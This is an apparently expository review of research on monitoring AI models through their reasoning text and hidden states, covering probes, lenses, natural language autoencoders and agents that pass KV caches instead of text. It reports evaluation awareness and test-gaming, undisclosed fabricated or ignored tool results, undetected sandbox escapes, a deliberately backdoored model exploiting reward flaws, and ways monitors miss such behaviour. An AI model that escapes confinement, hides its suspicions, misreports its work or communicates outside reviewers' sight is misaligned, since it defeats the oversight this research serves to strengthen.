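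The tasks that models can do without written reasoning are becoming harder. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests this with maths problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the institute's December results, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but they matter to the argument that long reasoning needs tokens, because a limit on unwritten reasoning is less reassuring if more tasks fit within it.

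In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI says it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. It found that better pretraining and some architectural changes increase what a model can do without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind UK AISI's December results, likewise finds that many properties monitors rely on are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

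Reviewing only an agent's actions doesn't avoid the problem. UK AISI asked a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, tested without its usual safeguards, to try to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are environments meant to confine an agent. In the least protected sandbox, it escaped without triggering an actions-only monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Those attempts exclude the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs.

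Extra text can also make a monitor worse. Exame describes a UK AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. The size of the effect is uncertain because OpenAI's published account omits the reason for the difference and the number of records. The two models are also closely related and may miss the same violations. OpenAI had temporarily asked UK AISI to process full reasoning text only with OpenAI models. The institute said this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

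### The case for reading the text

Despite these declines, reasoning text has practical advantages over hidden states. Anyone who knows the language can read it without the model's weights or special hardware, whereas a hidden state is evidence only for people who accept the tool used to interpret it. An investigator can quote a passage of reasoning in an incident report, and the provider, a regulator or a court can check the quotation and dispute what it means.

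Reasoning text can also reveal knowledge or intentions that actions leave ambiguous. In a UK AISI test described in Astra's system card, Astra worked on simulated hacking challenges where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. It often asked the user for permission to act, and in some runs it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those runs, Astra identified the messages as automated in its reasoning text, which makes a misunderstanding much less likely than it would seem from the actions alone. OpenAI makes a similar point about sandbagging, since a bad result looks much the same whether a model can't do a task or has chosen not to.

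*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that reasoning text can contain evidence of misbehaviour even when it misdescribes how the model reached its answer. One truthful sentence in a long record may be enough to start an investigation. A record with no sign of misbehaviour is weaker evidence that none occurred. Korbak and colleagues accept that monitoring reasoning text will miss some misbehaviour, and they recommend using it alongside other safety methods.

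Text review is also used outside experiments. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training reached the live internet in September 2026. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still going. The monitoring system includes models that read reasoning and tool calls, but its first layer uses probes on internal activity, so the detection can't be attributed to text review alone.

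### Inferring what the text left out

All these experiments use the model's behaviour to infer that its reasoning left something out. In the example with 30 runs, the model gave the hinted answer 18 times with the hint and 3 times without it. About 15 of the 18 answers are due to the hint, but nobody can tell which 15. If the reasoning in one of those 18 runs doesn't mention the hint, that run may be one of the three or so in which the hint made no difference. The reverse error is also possible, because a model can mention a hint that it didn't need.

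Hint tests also miss any influence that leaves the answer unchanged. If a model would have answered C anyway, a hint for C doesn't change its answer, even if the model now copies the hint instead of solving the problem.

Another method is to edit the reasoning text. Lanham and colleagues (2023), whose work Young summarises, cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it, then checked whether the answer changed. The effect varied considerably by task. An unchanged answer suggests that the model didn't depend on the edited passage, but it doesn't show what the model used instead. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the same objection to faithfulness tests in general, that they can be seen as measuring whether outputs are consistent rather than how the model works internally.

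Behaviour in a test may also differ from behaviour in use. In a November study that Exame describes, six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real coding sessions examined. These figures count only suspicions the models wrote down.

When reasoning text omits a hint that changed the answer, there are at least two possible explanations. The model's hidden states may have represented the hint as a reason for the answer, or the hint may have shifted the answer without the model forming anything it could have reported. The text can be identical in both cases, so telling them apart requires evidence from the computation itself. OpenAI notes that its evaluations could also score monitors that read internal state, which would allow direct comparison with monitors that read text.

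## Experiments on reading hidden states

Researchers must convert a hidden state's numbers into a readable form before they can find out whether it represented a hint as a reason. A probe gives a yes-or-no answer to one question chosen in advance, a lens produces a ranked list of words, and an activation verbalizer produces whole sentences. Tools with freer output can reveal things that nobody thought to look for, but their output is harder to check.

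All of these tools need access to the hidden states, so only a closed model's provider, and anyone it grants access to, can use them on that model.

### Linear probes

For a hidden state $h$, a linear probe computes

$$p = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $w$ is a list of learned weights, one for each number in $h$, and $b$ is a learned constant. The function $\sigma$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, so a score of −1 becomes 0.27 and a score of 3 becomes 0.95. To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records the hidden states at one layer, and adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is high for texts with the property and low for the rest. The model's own weights don't change. For Qwen3-8B, a probe has only 4,097 learned numbers.

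In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. The probes read layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote the training texts and labelled the test texts, which came from six other datasets, including medical notes and chatbot conversations. The best probes took a weighted average over all the tokens in a conversation.

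The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91 on these datasets. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes performed comparably to medium-sized language models, of roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters, that read the text. They need about a millionth of the computation those models use, because the monitored model has already produced the hidden states.

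A classifier with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes texts by mistake, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes texts and the best text monitor caught 55%. If 100 out of 100,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 of them and wrongly flag 999 others. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using probes as a first filter and having a language model reread the conversations with the least certain probe scores. Probes take little enough compute for routine use, and providers already run them in some Gemini and Claude products.

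Single words could mislead the probe. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". They had also left ambiguous texts out of the test data, so real traffic would probably be harder to classify. Any tool that reads hidden states can also fail when somebody optimises a model against it.

The study by McKenzie and colleagues is better evidence that probes need little compute than that hidden states contain information missing from the text. Whether a conversation is high-stakes can be judged from its text, and the largest text monitors did this better than the probes. The study leaves open whether some dangerous states can be detected only by looking inside the model.

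Hidden states could be more useful for detecting factual errors, because a wrong answer can read just like a right one. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models 500 trivia questions and trained probes to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They compared the probes with output confidence, calculated from the probabilities each model gave to the tokens of its answer. Confidence did better in all five models with 410 million parameters or more. The gap was largest for Pythia-6.9B, where confidence had an AUROC of 0.76 and the probe 0.66, though the abstract gives a larger gap than the results table does. Like hidden states, these probabilities are missing from a plain transcript, but whoever runs the model can get them without training a probe.

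The probe's advantage is that it can flag a likely error before the model has written anything, but the signal at that point was weak, with an AUROC of 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B. Roy and colleagues also tried to correct wrong answers by pushing the hidden state along the direction the probe had found. They tried six strengths on each model, and none corrected a wrong answer. The probes may have found a pattern that accompanies errors without causing them, but the attempt may also have failed because the researchers changed the hidden state at only one position. Their models had at most about seven billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that providers deploy.

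### Words in the middle layers

The "logit lens" method applies a model's token-scoring matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer. It works well in the last few layers but badly in earlier ones, where the model represents concepts in a different format. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which corrects for this difference in format, and tests it on Claude models.

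The lens estimates which words a model would become more likely to write, immediately or later, if someone nudged the hidden state slightly. For each layer $\ell$, Gurnee and colleagues compute

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

The derivative is a matrix that describes how a small change to the hidden state at position $t$ alters the top-layer vector at the same or a later position $t'$. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which leaves one matrix per layer. The averaging filters out effects that are peculiar to one prompt and keeps what a hidden state generally disposes the model to say. To read a particular hidden state, they compute

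$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\bigr),$$

where $W_U$ is the matrix that gives the token scores and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling step. The output is a ranked list of tokens.

Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. In the middle layers, the lens lists "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model uses this intermediate result by replacing it with "ant". Each token has its own direction among the hidden states, so they measured how far the hidden state extended in the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two amounts, leaving everything else unchanged. The answer changed to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet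 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Exchanging the animals took effect about 17% earlier than exchanging the answers directly, which suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out its number of legs. If the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8", both exchanges should have taken effect in the same layers.

The steps of longer calculations also appear in order. When Opus 4.5 evaluated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the value 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, then 42 in later layers, and finally 49.

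In another experiment, the researchers told a model to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a crooked painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". A reviewer reading only the transcript would see the instruction and a correctly copied sentence, but none of the model's arithmetic.

The lens also misses a lot. It covers only concepts that fit in one token, its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and the directions it finds account for at most 10% of the variation in hidden states. When Claude continued a passage whose lines had a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right column, but the lens showed no numbers. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked how long a line was. So the model may be doing a calculation even if the lens shows no sign of it.

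Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token. Claude could still classify sentiment and find answers in a passage almost as well as before, but with the most extensive removal, its accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero. Accuracy on maths word problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps. The written steps apparently hold intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to carry in its hidden states. A reviewer can read the written results but needs a tool like the lens for the rest.

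### How a natural language autoencoder works

A list of words doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If "reward" and "even" top the list, the model could be representing even numbers as rewarded or as not rewarded. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, presents a method that describes a hidden state in sentences. Nobody has correct descriptions to train such a tool on, so the researchers train a second model to turn each description back into a hidden state, and score the description by how close the result is to the original.

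A natural language autoencoder (NLA) starts with a hidden state $h$, taken from a middle or late layer of the target model and rescaled to length 1. The verbalizer is a modified copy of the target model. It receives a fixed prompt for a description, with $h$ in place of one special token's embedding, and writes a description $z$ of up to about 500 tokens.

The reconstructor is another copy of the target, cut off after the layer that $h$ came from. It reads only the description. A learned linear map (plus a constant) converts the hidden state of its last token into an estimate of $h$. The two models train together to reduce the average squared error:

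$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \text{AR}(z)\rVert^2,$$

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's estimate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

with $\bar h$ as the average hidden state. Guessing the average every time gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the hidden states lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the fraction is 0.7.

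Training that starts from plain copies of the target works poorly, because a language model has never received a middle-layer hidden state as input and writes nonsense about it. The researchers therefore use a warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and summarises what a language model would have to be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the hidden state at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce that hidden state from the summary. This brings the fraction to between 0.3 and 0.4.

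Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor most closely reproduces the original hidden state. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions during this stage. The finished NLAs in the paper explain 0.6 to 0.8 of the variance.

The loss does not reward a description for being true, or even readable, so the two models could develop a private code in which, say, the order of the bullet points carried information. In some early runs without the warm start, the descriptions did become garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the finished NLAs' descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

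### The rabbit couplet

The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model answered with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They took the hidden state at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. The verbalizer's description of that state mentioned a rabbit repeatedly, along with the possible rhyme "habit".

The verbalizer might simply have guessed, since anyone who knows that a poem is about carrots could think of rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this by editing the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors. If $\Delta$ is the edited vector minus the original one, they changed the model's hidden state at the line break to

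$$h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert},$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Then they let the model continue. In one run, the hunger became "like a ferocious mouse". At sufficient strength the "rabbit" endings disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common. The edit succeeded about half the time, and some of the other attempts produced muddled lines, such as one about a mouse in a cat's house.

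This is good evidence that the model had already represented the rhyme at the line break. It doesn't confirm the rest of the description, which also wrongly attributed a phrase about a white jacket to the prompt.

Adding a vector made from the word "mouse" could also just make "mouse" more likely in any sentence. Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's descriptions and altered the hidden state to match. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change, even though the edit didn't specify a number. However, the original behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through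 Anthropic's public interface.

### What Anthropic found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release safety audit of Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a Russian reply, the verbalizer's descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, which a reader of the transcript might take for the trigger. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

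Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. The descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the model used it, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers suspected that the training data contained prompts that someone had translated into English, paired with answers left in the original language. They searched the data and found such pairs. This is the most convincing case study in the paper, because the training data exist independently of the verbalizer's output.

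The audit also found that Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored the results of its tools. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. A reviewer could find the mismatch in the log of tool calls, but not the reason for it. The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the conflict but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. They checked this explanation with attribution graphs, which estimate how much each internal feature contributes to an output. The graphs showed that the model drew on both numbers, but more strongly on the one it had computed.

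Anthropic also looked for cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test without writing that it had. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had the verbalizer describe the hidden state at each one. They counted a response as "aware" if any description indicated a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports a rate of 16% in a test of destructive coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The rate was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and below 1% in real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data.

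The comparison with real conversations is essential because each response has 50 descriptions, and any one of them could be a false alarm. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of 1,000, about 5% of responses would count as aware. In a sample of coding sessions from inside Anthropic, the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations. Using this as a rough noise level, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rates above 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never wrote that it suspected a test.

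Nobody can compare these rates with the model's beliefs, because there is no independent record of them. The researchers instead made changes that should raise or lower the model's suspicion. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the measured rate, and subtracting it lowered the rate. Rewriting the prompts to sound more like real requests also tended to lower it. The measure seems to change in the expected direction, but a rate of 26% doesn't mean the model was 26% sure it was being tested.

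The NLA can also miss suspicions that the model states in writing. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, reading the model's responses revealed its suspicion of being tested more often than the NLA did. This was partly because a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss a short passage in a long response. But even right next to the written suspicion, the descriptions of the hidden states showed no sign of it.

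### An audit with a known answer

Researchers can't look up a production model's true motives, so Anthropic also tried NLAs on a model it had given a secret motive. This variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 had learned to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because its training data included fake research claiming that reward models prefer such recipes. An auditing agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could question the model and use various tools. The agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew its odd habits exploited these flaws.

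Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA but no access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of audits. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools.

When agents could search the data from the model's first stage of training, search alone worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA's advantage also depended on which layer it read. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a relevant feature. The output of NLAs for a layer two-thirds of the way through included individual habits but not the motive behind them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to choose.

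### Invented details and high costs

Verbalizers' descriptions regularly contain false claims. One NLA wrongly described a text about Korean historical records as mentioning a particular chronicle. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. Claims were also more likely to be true if they appeared in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods.

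These reliability figures are for claims about the input text, which a person can check. Auditors most want claims about what the model was planning or suspecting, but the researchers have no direct way to measure how many of those are false.

More training may not reduce false claims. In Anthropic's NLAs, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training went on. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models, describes confabulation as growing under the standard training method. The paper proposes Flow-NLA, which scores a description by the whole range of hidden states it could fit instead of a single reconstruction. It reports that this limits the growth in confabulation while keeping the descriptions as informative. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*,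 Bazzani and Mossing (2026) addressed false claims more directly by using a language model to reward true claims and penalise false ones. Doing this briefly at the end of training made the descriptions substantially more accurate, but when they did it throughout training, the verbalizer learned to be vague.

The method also takes a lot of compute. Training an NLA for the open model Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs, not counting the warm start. Each description takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 100,000-token agent run at one layer would produce around 50 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agent transcripts are often longer than that, so an auditor has to choose which parts to examine, usually with only the text as a guide.

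Averaging hidden states over a stretch of text before describing them would reduce the computation needed. Bazzani and Mossing found that this helped when the relevant information was spread over many tokens. In one of their tests, a required tool was broken and Qwen3-8B made up the result without disclosing it. Averaging over that passage made the verbalizer more likely to mention the fabrication. In another test, a model had to keep a word secret, and averaging diluted the signs of the word, which were concentrated at the start of the reply.

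### Asking questions of a hidden state

An investigator might want to ask about a topic directly instead of waiting for a description to mention it. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about a hidden state, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on conversations for which they already know the answer, often because an instruction in the prompt determined it. Karvonen and colleagues introduced the term, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, starting from partly trained verbalizers.

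Simple rephrasings changed the oracles' scores by as much as 10%. The oracles could also be confidently wrong. One oracle generated a false explanation involving memorable brand names when asked about a response concerning electronic locks. A question cues a plausible answer, so an oracle's answer that confirms an auditor's suspicion is weaker evidence than a verbalizer's unprompted output that makes the same point.

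### Do verbalizers only restate the input?

A verbalizer is a capable language model, so if it can work out from the hidden state what text the target model was reading, it can write something sensible about that text from its own knowledge. An auditor who already had the transcript would then learn nothing new about the target.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested this with two earlier methods. Patchscopes inserts one hidden state into a prompt and needs no training if the verbalizer is the same model as the target. LIT trains the verbalizer to answer questions from all of a layer's hidden states, much like an activation oracle. The questions asked for facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a control, the researchers gave the same language model the question and the input text, but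 no hidden states.

| Method | Input | Accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy, Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIT | All hidden states of a layer | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | One hidden state | 38% | 27% |
| Control | The text, no hidden states | 64% | 68% |

On average, the control equalled or beat both methods. LIT did better in a few categories, such as athletes' sports in Llama, but not consistently. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from the hidden states, then gave the recovered text to an ordinary language model. The language model answered about as well as LIT in most categories. One would expect this if hidden states almost always determine the text, as Nikolaou and colleagues argue.

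Li and colleagues also gave the verbalizer knowledge that the target model lacked. The verbalizer often used this knowledge in its answers, as if the target had it too. An auditor who uses a verbalizer to check whether a model knows something dangerous could get a false positive.

These experiments predate NLAs and asked questions that a reader of the text could answer anyway. They show that earlier benchmarks were poor evidence for verbalizers, but they don't rule out that a verbalizer can report more than what is in the input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly concede that a language model with the full input would probably do well on the tasks they used to track training. In defence of NLAs, they point out that the verbalizer sees only one hidden state, so it has less to draw inferences from than a reader of the whole transcript. The rabbit experiment also supports NLAs, because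 editing the description changed what the model wrote next.

Their audit of the Haiku variant is more ambiguous. They built the verbalizer from the model they were auditing, so the verbalizer's weights already contained traces of the fake research. When its descriptions mentioned flaws in reward models, the information may have come from the hidden state, those weights, or both. This matters a great deal to an auditor who needs to know what the model was representing at a particular moment, but little if the goal is only to find the motive.

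Bazzani and Mossing reply more directly to Li and colleagues, but their work isn't independent, since Mossing works at Anthropic and co-wrote the original NLA paper. They gave Qwen3-8B either a text or NLA descriptions of its own hidden states from reading that text, then asked it to judge a blog author's age, a book's period, or an essay writer's native language. It did better with the descriptions for almost all of the 32 phrasings of each question. The hidden states evidently contained clues that the model didn't use when it answered from the text itself.

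But when Bazzani and Mossing gave the text alone to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, it was far more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with the descriptions. The text already contained the information, but Qwen3-8B couldn't report it. For auditing a weak model, having a stronger model read the text may therefore work better than using a verbalizer. That option isn't available when the audited model is already among the strongest.

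### Identifying a hidden state without explaining it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) also objects to the training goal. It argues that good reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out the right hidden state. Such a description can still be wrong about what the hidden state does in the model. The false claim about the Korean chronicle is a mild example, because it names a work that the text never mentions but still points the reconstructor towards Korean history.

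Some experiments support natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe hidden states in words. Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that his model's descriptions picked out the correct hidden state from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But according to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), simple linear probes classified the same hidden states better than NLAs did. Bazzani and Mossing found that after the first 100 rounds of training, their NLAs became worse at revealing a book's period and the methods behind unwritten maths answers, even as reconstruction of the hidden states continued to improve.

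*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also questions whether reconstruction is a fair test, because the reconstructor that scores the verbalizer was trained with it. The paper adds an independent reconstructor to score the descriptions and identifies wording that works only for the original pair. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code of this kind in a paraphrasing test, but they kept the original reconstructor, and a code based on unusual uses of ordinary concepts could survive paraphrasing.

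NLAs can still be useful despite this objection. In the language-switching case, a verbalizer's description led to a file of faulty training data, and the description only had to be good enough to suggest where to look. But the objection does mean that a description alone is poor evidence of why a model did something. An incident report would need to support the description with an experiment or a document.

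### Back to the hint

Bazzani and Mossing also tried to detect whether a hint had caused a wrong answer. They showed Qwen3-8B a set of 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square beside one option. The square marked the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen3-8B got the last question wrong, they removed the misleading square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced it. A language model then read the NLA's description of the hidden state at the last square and judged whether the hint had been responsible.

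The judgements improved only early in the NLA's training. Giving the verbalizer more layers and earlier tokens helped on most of the other tests but not on this one. Bazzani and Mossing cite a similar result from Karvonen and colleagues, who tried to predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read hidden states, including NLAs, did no better than a method that used only the transcript.

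One explanation Bazzani and Mossing offer is that hidden states may contain little information of this kind. A hidden state comes from a run with the hint, while the question is what the model would have done without it. The model has no obvious need to compute that to answer. Running the model repeatedly with and without the hint, as Guan and colleagues do, measures the hint's average effect more directly and needs no access to hidden states.

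## Experiments that pass KV caches between agents

A person needs a probe or a verbalizer to read a model's internal state, but a second copy of the same model can use the keys and values directly because they are already in the form its attention layers use. Several research groups have used this to build systems in which agents pass each other KV caches instead of written messages. This removes text that a reviewer could have read, so it matters what the caches carry and whether anyone can check them.

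### Skipping the message

When agents communicate in text, writing the message is the slow part because the sender generates it one token at a time. The receiver then processes the same text again to compute its own keys and values. Passing the sender's KV cache to the receiver avoids both steps, and may also transfer information that the sender computed but would not have included in its message.

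*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents LatentMAS, which replaces almost all of the agents' text. In its sequential version, four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text.

Each of the first three agents reads the question and its own instructions as ordinary tokens. It then takes a fixed number of latent steps, at most 80 in the experiments, in which its top-layer hidden state becomes its next input. Coconut needed special training for this. LatentMAS uses off-the-shelf models and multiplies each hidden state $h$ by a matrix that makes it resemble a token embedding:

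$$e = hW_a, \qquad W_a \approx W_{\text{out}}^{\dagger}W_{\text{in}}.$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ is the embedding table, $W_{\text{out}}$ is the matrix that gives the token scores, and $\dagger$ marks the pseudo-inverse, the nearest thing to an inverse for a matrix that isn't square. The program then copies the agent's keys and values from each layer and puts them before the next agent's keys and values in the same layer. The next agent can attend to the previous agent's tokens and latent steps as if they were earlier parts of its own context.

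Zou and colleagues prove that this handover loses nothing, in the sense that the receiver produces the same output whether it gets the sender's cache or processes the sender's inputs and latent steps itself. The proof works up layer by layer and, like replay, relies on identical weights and inputs giving identical keys and values. It therefore requires both agents to run on the same model. The theorem doesn't show that the latent steps contain anything useful, or that the receiver uses the cache it gets.

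In LatentMAS, an agent receives a cache covering everything its predecessor processed. The cache includes the keys and values of the predecessor's instructions, which the predecessor might never have quoted in a message. In the text version of the same system, an agent receives only the question and its predecessor's written reasoning.

A second theorem in the paper implies that a latent step in Qwen3-8B can be 377 times as efficient as a written token. The theorem assumes that each hidden state is built from 4,096 independent concepts, each absent, positive or negative. Like Liu's estimate for hidden states, this figure describes capacity rather than measured content.

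### Reported gains

The table gives Zou and colleagues' results for Qwen3-8B with the four agents running in sequence. MedQA contains questions from medical licensing exams, ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and MBPP+ contains programming tasks.

| Benchmark | One agent | Four agents, text | Four agents, caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.1%, 449 s | 92.3%, 1,739 s | 93.8%, 543 s |
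| ARC-Challenge | 91.0%, 266 s | 94.6%, 2,059 s | 94.4%, 703 s |
| MedQA | 53.0%, 476 s | 75.0%, 1,923 s | 75.3%, 928 s |
| MBPP+ | 64.8%, 1,064 s | 69.5%, 3,628 s | 74.6%, 1,275 s |

The paper's headline accuracy gain of up to 14.6% is the average gain over a single agent. Over agents that exchange text, the average gain was 2.8% in this arrangement and 4.6% in another, where several specialists report to a summariser. LatentMAS improved efficiency much more than accuracy, generating 71% to 84% fewer tokens than the text version and running about four times as fast, though it usually took longer than one agent working alone.

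Zou and colleagues also tried replacing one half of the method at a time. When agents kept the latent steps but sent text instead of KV caches, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 93.8% to 85.5%. But in that test they passed on only the last 128 tokens of each message, and the ordinary text version scored 92.3%, so the drop may come from cutting the messages short.

LatentMAS has a "debug mode" for inspecting what its silent agents are doing. Each agent writes a text response alongside its latent steps, starting from the same context, but the program still passes only the cache to the next agent. Zou and colleagues checked 100 of these texts by hand on GSM8K. The text was correct in 77 of the 80 cases where the final answer was right, and contained an error in 18 of the 20 cases where the final answer was wrong. They conclude that the text is a reliable probe of the latent steps, but the evidence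 is weaker than that because the text is a second attempt at the problem, not a translation of the first. Both attempts are likely to fail on a hard problem, so their results would agree even if the reasoning differed. Debug mode also generates the text that the system was designed to avoid.

### Swapping the cache

A gain in accuracy doesn't show what a cache contributed. The receiver may use the sender's work on the question, or it may just do better with any well-formed cache in front of its prompt. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, separate these explanations by replacing the cache at the moment of handover and leaving everything else alone. They compare four main conditions:

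- **True:** the receiver gets the cache that the sender produced for this question.
- **Mismatched:** it gets the cache that the sender produced for another question in the same batch.
- **Zeroed:** it gets a cache of the same size, filled with zeros.
- **Random:** it gets random numbers with the same average and spread as the real cache in each layer.

The mismatched cache is the important control. Across a batch, the receiver gets exactly the same caches in the true and mismatched conditions, and only the pairing with questions changes. Cheng and colleagues call the resulting difference in accuracy the pairing effect:

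$$\tau = \text{accuracy}_{\text{true}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{mismatched}}.$$

If the receiver uses the sender's thoughts about the question, $\tau$ should be above zero.

They first tested LatentMAS on questions that the receiver couldn't answer alone. The sender read four invented facts, each pairing two random seven-letter strings, such as "invyqqz" with "zevrlel". The receiver saw only a question that named one string and asked which of four other strings was paired with it. In a fifth condition, the receiver got a cache from a sender that had read four irrelevant facts in the same format.

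On Qwen3-8B, the receiver answered all 500 questions correctly in each of three runs with the true cache. With the irrelevant facts, it got 23% to 25% right, which is what guessing would give. The results were similar when the facts came in short prose paragraphs. Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's Phi-4 also scored close to 100% with the true cache, and Mistral-Nemo-12B scored about 85%.

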